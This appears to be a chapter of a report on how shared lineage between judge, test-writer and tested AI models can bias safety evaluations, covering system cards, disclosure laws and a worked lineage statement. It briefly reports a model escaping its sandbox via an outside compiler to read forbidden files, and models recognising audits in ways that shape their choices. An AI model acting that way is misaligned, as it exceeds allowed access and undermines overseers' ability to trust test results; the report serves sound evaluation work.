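Anthropic released the next versions on 9 November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that these are again one underlying model under two names, so an evaluator who used Fable 5.2 to judge Mythos 5.2 would in effect have the model grade itself. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful differences between the new system card's training section and earlier ones, so the new card probably still doesn't name the generators.

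The new card also has figures on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic measured it. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states examined each audit transcript, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the awareness appeared to shape a concrete choice. 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 35% of Mythos 5.1's.

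cheema argues that the card does not make clear how common this awareness is, and says little about whether it makes the model behave better or worse. There is a further difficulty for anyone tracing the models involved. The 43% is a warning about how far to trust the audit, and it too comes from a judge. In a similar analysis of Mythos 5.1, the investigator was a Claude model, Claude grouped its findings, and people then reviewed the groups. Publishing the share of individual scores that people agreed with would make the warning easier to interpret.

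### OpenAI, Google and open developers

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026 and revised its alignment section six days later. The revision clarifies which alignment evaluations OpenAI built after training and how training relates to its honeypot evaluation, which gives the model a tempting opportunity to misbehave. Knowing which evaluations were built after training helps detect contamination, because a model cannot have trained on a test that did not yet exist, though it may still have trained on a similar one, particularly if the same generator wrote both. OpenAI also cautions that an absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in every setting.

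OpenAI built another set of tests from challenging requests, taken from real use and from people deliberately trying to provoke unsafe answers. GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol. Human-written requests largely avoid test-writer bias, but they can still favour a newer model. If OpenAI chose requests because Sol had handled them badly, Sol would look worse than it does on typical requests, much like the models that Gray Swan's contestants targeted. Readers need to know who wrote the requests, how OpenAI selected them, and which model or person graded the answers.

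Google's model cards have a "model dependencies" field that other developers could copy. In the card for Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model for controlling robots, Google DeepMind (2026) uses this field to name Gemini 3.5 Flash as the base model. An evaluator can then see that Gemini 3.5 Flash would be a closely related judge. A base model is only one kind of ancestor, so the field would be more useful if it also covered the models that generated training data and those that graded answers during training.

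Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes model cards as a source of "essential information", including limitations and safety performance. Google explains more of its reasoning about severe risks in separate reports. In the one for Gemini 3 Pro, it says it identified scenarios for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm from public literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own experts' judgement. Using human sources makes it less likely that a model's blind spots determined which dangers Google considered, but models could still have written the individual test questions or graded the answers.

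Developers of open models can make a judge's relation to the tested model much easier to check. An evaluator can tell from NVIDIA's documents, for example, that a Qwen judge would be related to Nemotron 3 Super, but couldn't identify a related judge for Mythos 5.1 from the phrase "other models". An open lineage doesn't by itself make a safety evaluation independent, and the developer still has to say who wrote the scenarios and who judged them.

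### What outside evaluators add

Outside evaluators bring their own scenarios and software, and can find behaviour that a developer's models miss. One of Anthropic's partners gave Fable 5.1 a task inside a sandbox, an isolated environment, but let it send code to a compiler outside it. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to read files it should not have had access to. Anthropic rated the incident low-severity because the model did not hide its actions or alter anything outside the test. It acknowledged that outside evaluators, not its internal evaluations, had caught this and other recent incidents.

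The partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing in the same evaluation, so the partner had also missed the behaviour at first. Having a different organisation run an evaluation improves the chance of finding a problem, but somebody still has to notice it among thousands of transcripts.

An independent evaluator can still depend on the developer's evidence. METR, which evaluates the abilities of leading AI models, assessed whether Mythos 5.1 could speed up AI research. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few of its own tests over ten business days, with access to the model's reasoning. If a judge model related to Mythos 5.1 had inflated any of the 212 scores, METR's assessment could have been wrong as a result.

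METR clearly discloses that Anthropic did not pay for the work, that Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft summary, and that METR approved the final text. METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.2 under the same arrangement and concluded that the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results. METR based this conclusion mainly on information from Anthropic and on its own test using a version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR has since published a broader assessment of AI research at Anthropic that draws on much more internal information.

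How much shared lineage between models matters depends on the task. A program can time a training run, so the speedrun doesn't need a model as judge. In another METR task, Sunlight, the model carries out open-ended research and writes a report. The report needs a judge, and if METR uses a model for this, that model's relation to Claude matters as much as it would in Anthropic's own tests.

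## Writing and checking a lineage statement for a safety claim

A lineage statement gives the generators and judges behind a safety claim, their relationships to the tested model, and how much those relationships change the result. None of the main documentation laws requires a complete statement, but several laws and guidelines cover parts of it. A developer may therefore have already published some of these facts, and a reviewer can check the statement against them.

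### What current rules ask for

Standard documentation for AI began with two academic proposals from the late 2010s, datasheets for datasets and model cards for models. Some documentation is now required by law. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, including open ones, to publish a summary of their training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Companies that sign the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (2025) also commit to documenting their models, and can use a separate form to do so. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to describe their training data on their websites. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, has the full text under *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024).

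Evaluators have voluntary guidance. In July 2026, nine countries and the EU published *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. A related post by Canada's industry department (ISED), *What information should AI evaluators share?*, recommends what to disclose.

| Rule or guidance | What it covers | Who sees the answers |
|---|---|---|
| EU training summary | Teachers and models that graded answers during training, by name if they are on the market. No test writers or judges | Everyone |
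| EU documentation form | The model's exact identity and evidence of its provenance | The EU's AI Office and national authorities on request. Companies that build on the model receive some items without asking |
| California AB 2013 | Whether the developer used synthetic data, but not which model generated it. Possibly the source of test data. No judges | Everyone |
| Network guidance | Judges, including their logs, their bias and their agreement with people | Whoever the evaluator shares its records with |
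| ISED guidance | Judges, including their version and prompt, and the contents of the test set | Everyone by default, except for sensitive details |

The EU summary comes closest to a list of teachers. A developer that trained a model on another model's outputs, through distillation or AI feedback in reinforcement learning, must name that other model if it is on the market and link to its summary if one exists. The developer must also name any general-purpose model on the EU market that it fine-tuned to make the new one. A reader can follow these links upstream, as in a lineage graph. If Heron counted as a general-purpose model, its summary would have to name Osprey 1.

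But the summary can leave out an important ancestor. It does not cover models that only cleaned or enriched the data, such as one that filtered the training set. A provider might also leave out a model that rewrote the data, the way Qwen rewrote code for Olmo 3. Providers only have to name public datasets that exceed 3% of all the public data they used for that type of content. A developer could therefore fine-tune on GPT4-LLM-Cleaned, the public collection of GPT-4's answers, and name neither the collection nor GPT-4. Providers have to give some information about their own unreleased generators, but not necessarily their names. They also don't have to disclose how much data came from each source, although Li and colleagues found more preference leakage when a teacher supplied a larger share.

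The European Commission designed the summary mainly for copyright holders and others with legal rights in the data, which may be why providers do not have to state who wrote or graded a test. The AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish a summary.

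The documentation form is much less public. Its first fields, which Dastra's *Model Documentation Form* reproduces, include a unique identifier for the model and evidence of its provenance. The *Model Documentation Form* itself uses crosses to mark who may receive each item. Independent evaluators are not among the recipients, so a company that builds a product on a model may know more about the model than a researcher who tests that product.

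AB 2013 requires developers to disclose whether they used "synthetic data generation", which it defines narrowly as using seed data to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. A teacher model's answers to a list of prompts may not fit this definition. However, the law counts testing and validating as part of training, so developers arguably have to disclose the sources or owners of their test sets too.

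AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since 2022. xAI is trying to block it. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that a district judge refused in March to block the law temporarily. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November but had not published a decision by 28 November, and the law remains in force.

The Network advises evaluators to compare a judge's verdicts with human verdicts on a representative sample and to check the judge for bias, but it does not mention kinship as a possible cause of bias. Its guidance also excludes tests of how a model is inclined to behave, so it does not formally cover behavioural audits like Anthropic's. The guidance builds on a draft from the US standards agency NIST, which invited comments until 31 March 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.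 NIST's list of updates from early December shows no final version.

Two other voluntary schemes could include lineage information. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is an academic scorecard of how open developers are. AI bills of materials are machine-readable inventories of a system's components. Neither requires a developer to name its teacher or judge models.

### The fields of a usable statement

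Readers can seldom check a published score against a second source. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 100,000 results and reports that, for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had published a score. When several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. The format proposed in the paper records whether the developer or someone else ran a test, but a lineage statement also has to record how the models are related.

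The last column of this table separates what existing rules or guidance ask for from what is new.

| Field | What to write | Existing basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The exact wording, the tested model's version and settings, and the date of the test | The Network and ISED recommend most of this |
| Roles | The exact version of every teacher, test writer, simulated user and judge, and of any model that filtered data or graded answers during training | The EU summary requires many teachers, and ISED recommends naming the judge. The rest is new |
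| Known kinship | How each judge and test writer is related to the tested model, through weights, training data, model family or shared reference material | The EU summary requires the model that the developer fine-tuned. The rest is new |
| Evidence and date | The document, code or test that supports each link, how certain the link is, and when somebody last checked it | New |
| Unknowns | Each gap in the record and the relations it could hide | The EU requires providers of older models to state and justify gaps in their summaries. The rest is new |
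| Checks run | Each check, its sample size, its result and what it could have missed | The Network recommends checking judges against people and for bias. The rest is new |
| Effect on the claim | A corrected figure with an interval, or a narrower claim | ISED recommends intervals and a list of limitations. Correcting for a related judge is new |
| Interests | Who ran the evaluation, who paid for it, and their relation to the developer | ISED recommends disclosing the relation. Naming who paid is new |

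The roles field should give each model's dated version, because a provider may update the model behind a product name such as "Osprey 2" without changing the name. Under known kinship, "none" should mean that somebody looked for a relation and found nothing. If nobody looked, the entry belongs under unknowns.

### A completed statement for Heron

Suppose Heron's company announced in October that 98% of Heron's answers were safe. The figure comes from the company's first evaluation, in which Osprey 2 wrote 1,000 questions, judged Heron's answers and passed 980 of them. Pharmacists later rechecked 100 randomly chosen passed answers and found 6 unsafe.

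| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | "98% of Heron's answers about medicines are safe." Heron 1.0 with its standard settings, tested on 5 October 2026 |
| Roles | Teacher: Osprey 1, March 2025 version. Test writer and judge: Osprey 2, June 2026 version |
| Known kinship | Heron trained on 50,000 answers from Osprey 1. Osprey 2 is Osprey 1's successor. Heron shares no weights with either |
| Evidence and date | Heron's training records and the Osprey developer's release notes, both checked on 20 November 2026 |
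| Unknowns | The Osprey developer does not publish its training data. Heron's base model trained on web text that may include other models' outputs |
| Checks run | Pharmacists rechecked 100 random passes, using a different reference from the drug table behind Heron's training answers. They found 6 unsafe. Nobody has rechecked the 20 failed answers or tested Heron on questions written by people |
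| Effect on the claim | Replace 98% with an estimated 92% (95% interval 86–95%), and limit the claim to questions like those Osprey 2 wrote |
| Interests | Heron's company ran the evaluation and paid the pharmacists |

The corrected figure comes from one multiplication:

estimated safe rate = share of answers the judge passed × share of rechecked passes that were safe

This gives 0.98 × 0.94, or about 92%. Wilson's method, a standard way to calculate an interval for a percentage, gives 87.5% to 97.2% for the share of passes that were safe. Multiplying both ends by 0.98 gives an interval of roughly 86% to 95% for the 92% estimate.

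The calculation assumes that all 20 answers Osprey 2 failed were unsafe. Even if all of them were safe, the estimate would rise only to about 94%. The pharmacists should still check them, since this would take little time.

A confidence interval can be badly wrong if it ignores the judge's errors. The interval calculated from Osprey 2's verdicts alone would be about 97% to 99%, which doesn't overlap with the corrected one. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly and has an interval of 74% to 89%. That range accounts for chance in which questions were on the test, but it is reliable only if the grading was right.

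The pharmacists agreed with 94% of the passes they rechecked, but if 6% of all 980 passes were unsafe, Osprey 2 missed about 59 unsafe answers and caught only 20. It therefore caught about a quarter of the unsafe answers, or between 14% and 42% allowing for the small sample. Readers could not learn this from a statement that reported only the agreement rate.

Rechecking more answers would narrow the interval. If the pharmacists rechecked 400 passes and found 24 unsafe, the estimate would still be 92%, with an interval of about 89% to 94%. The Network suggests prediction-powered inference for judges in general, a technique that uses a small human-labelled sample to correct a large set of automatic verdicts. The calculation for Heron follows the same principle.

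The six unsafe answers do not prove that kinship caused the errors, but the company should correct its claim whatever the cause.

Rechecking also does not cover questions that Osprey 2 never generated, such as one about the herbal remedy. A small sample can also miss rare dangers. Even if none of the 100 rechecked answers could have killed a patient, up to about 3% of the passing answers, or 29 answers, still could. The company would need much more evidence to claim that Heron never recommends a fatal combination.

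### How a reviewer tests the statement

A reviewer should begin with the evaluation code and logs. The code shows everywhere the evaluation used a model, including for minor jobs such as repairing badly formatted answers, and the logs should record which version ran. Any model that appears there but not in the lineage statement needs an explanation. The reviewer can then compare the statement with the developer's other documents. If the EU summary names a teacher that the statement leaves out, one of them is wrong or out of date. If the statement names a teacher that the summary leaves out, that is weaker evidence of a mistake, because the summary is allowed to omit some generators.

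The reviewer should also choose which passed answers people recheck, since a developer might pick easy ones, even unintentionally. Pharmacists who know that every answer has already passed may agree too quickly. It is better to hide the verdicts and mix in some failed answers, which the reviewer then leaves out when calculating the error rate among passes.

Planting unsafe answers is an easier way to estimate how many the judge misses. Pharmacists could write 50 unsafe answers in Heron's style, and the reviewer could submit them to Osprey 2 along with ordinary ones. If Osprey 2 caught 15, its catch rate would be 30%, with an interval of about 19% to 44%. Finding 50 unsafe answers by rechecking random passes would mean reading more than 800. The pharmacists' mistakes may be more obvious than Heron's, so this test works best alongside a random sample.

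No law or guideline specifies when a related judge should invalidate a safety claim. The following rules are a reasonable starting point, given how often both related and unrelated judges miss errors.

| What the statement shows | What the reviewer should do |
|---|---|
| The judge is related to the tested model, and people rechecked a random sample of its passes | Use the corrected figure |
| The judge is related, and nobody rechecked its passes | Block the claim until somebody does |
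| The judge has no known relation, but nobody rechecked its passes | Weaken the claim, because unrelated judges can share errors with the tested model |
| The judge's exact version is missing | Ask for the logs, and treat the judge as related until they arrive |
| The test writer is related to the tested model | Limit the claim to that kind of question until the model has taken a test written by people |
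| The developer will not name its teachers, but people graded a random sample of answers | Accept the grading, but treat contamination as an open question |
| The lower end of the corrected interval is below the required safety level | Block the claim |

If Heron's company had promised that at least 95% of answers would be safe, the last rule would block its claim. If it had promised 85%, the grading evidence would be barely enough, but the rule on related test writers would still limit the claim to questions like Osprey 2's.

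Human graders can therefore still check a safety claim when a model's ancestry is unknown. Pharmacists, for example, can find Heron's unsafe answers without knowing which model produced its training data. A claim needs more human grading when the developer can establish less about the model's lineage.

### Trade secrets, legal exposure and labour

The strongest objection to disclosure is that it could help competitors. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI calls California's AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" in its lawsuit and argues that information about training datasets is valuable because it is not public. xAI later argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect, according to Popular AI. Alston & Bird's *California Passes Generative AI Training Transparency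 Bill* points out that the law has no explicit exemption for trade secrets. xAI also argues that the law is too vague and violates its right to free speech.

California replies that it asks only for high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, supports the state in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), arguing that the law informs users and does not appear to burden xAI's speech unduly. At the appeal hearing, one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand such information ends. The question is fair for a law that covers 12 broad topics, but a lineage statement requires much less information.

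The objection is also much weaker for some fields than for others. Naming the judge, or saying whether it also generated training data, reveals far less than listing every teacher. The EU has already settled on a compromise in which providers publicly name the generators that are on the market but keep the exact data mixture secret.

Legal exposure may be a bigger deterrent. Many AI companies forbid customers from using outputs to train competing models, so a developer that names a teacher may be admitting that it broke a contract. This gives the developer a reason to hide the link a reviewer most needs to know about. A false statement would create its own legal risks, so a developer in this position should write "not disclosed" rather than "none known", which lets the reviewer apply the stricter rule.

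Most of the fields take a manageable amount of work. At five minutes per answer, a pharmacist could recheck 100 passes in a little over eight hours, compared with 83 hours for all 1,000 answers. Keeping up the documentation is harder. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results they examined lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them, and they note that developers and evaluators have not widely adopted earlier forms that had to be filled in by hand. A script should therefore fill in the roles and versions from the evaluation logs, leaving people to write the fields that need judgement, such as unknowns and the effect on the claim.

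### Confidential disclosure to an auditor

A developer could give an auditor the full list of generators and publish only the answers that readers need. ISED recommends a similar arrangement for sensitive test details, with separate levels of disclosure for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments and independent overseers, and for the developer of the tested model. The EU documentation form also includes information that authorities can access but the public cannot.

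For Heron, the auditor might publish this: "The judge belongs to the same family as a model that generated training data. We examined the training code and the evaluation logs. Pharmacists rechecked 100 passes that we selected, and the corrected safe rate is 92%." Readers would learn that the judge is related to a model that generated Heron's training data, but not which company made that model.

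The auditor should answer questions only about the judges and test writers that took part in the evaluation. If outsiders could ask about any model, they could check every model on the market and reconstruct the secret list.

Under this arrangement, readers have to trust the auditor instead of the developer. The auditor's report should disclose who paid for the work and whether the developer could edit it. The report should also name any models the auditor used and explain how they are related to the tested model.

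Testing on secret questions can further reduce the need for disclosure. In July, NIST launched a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers cannot see, which lowers the risk of contamination even if a developer discloses nothing about its training data. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026), the first three tasks are in image analysis, so the programme would not yet help Heron.

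An auditor needs access to the training code and logs as well as the developer's list of generators. With only the list, the auditor can check whether the judge is on it, but not whether the developer left a generator out.
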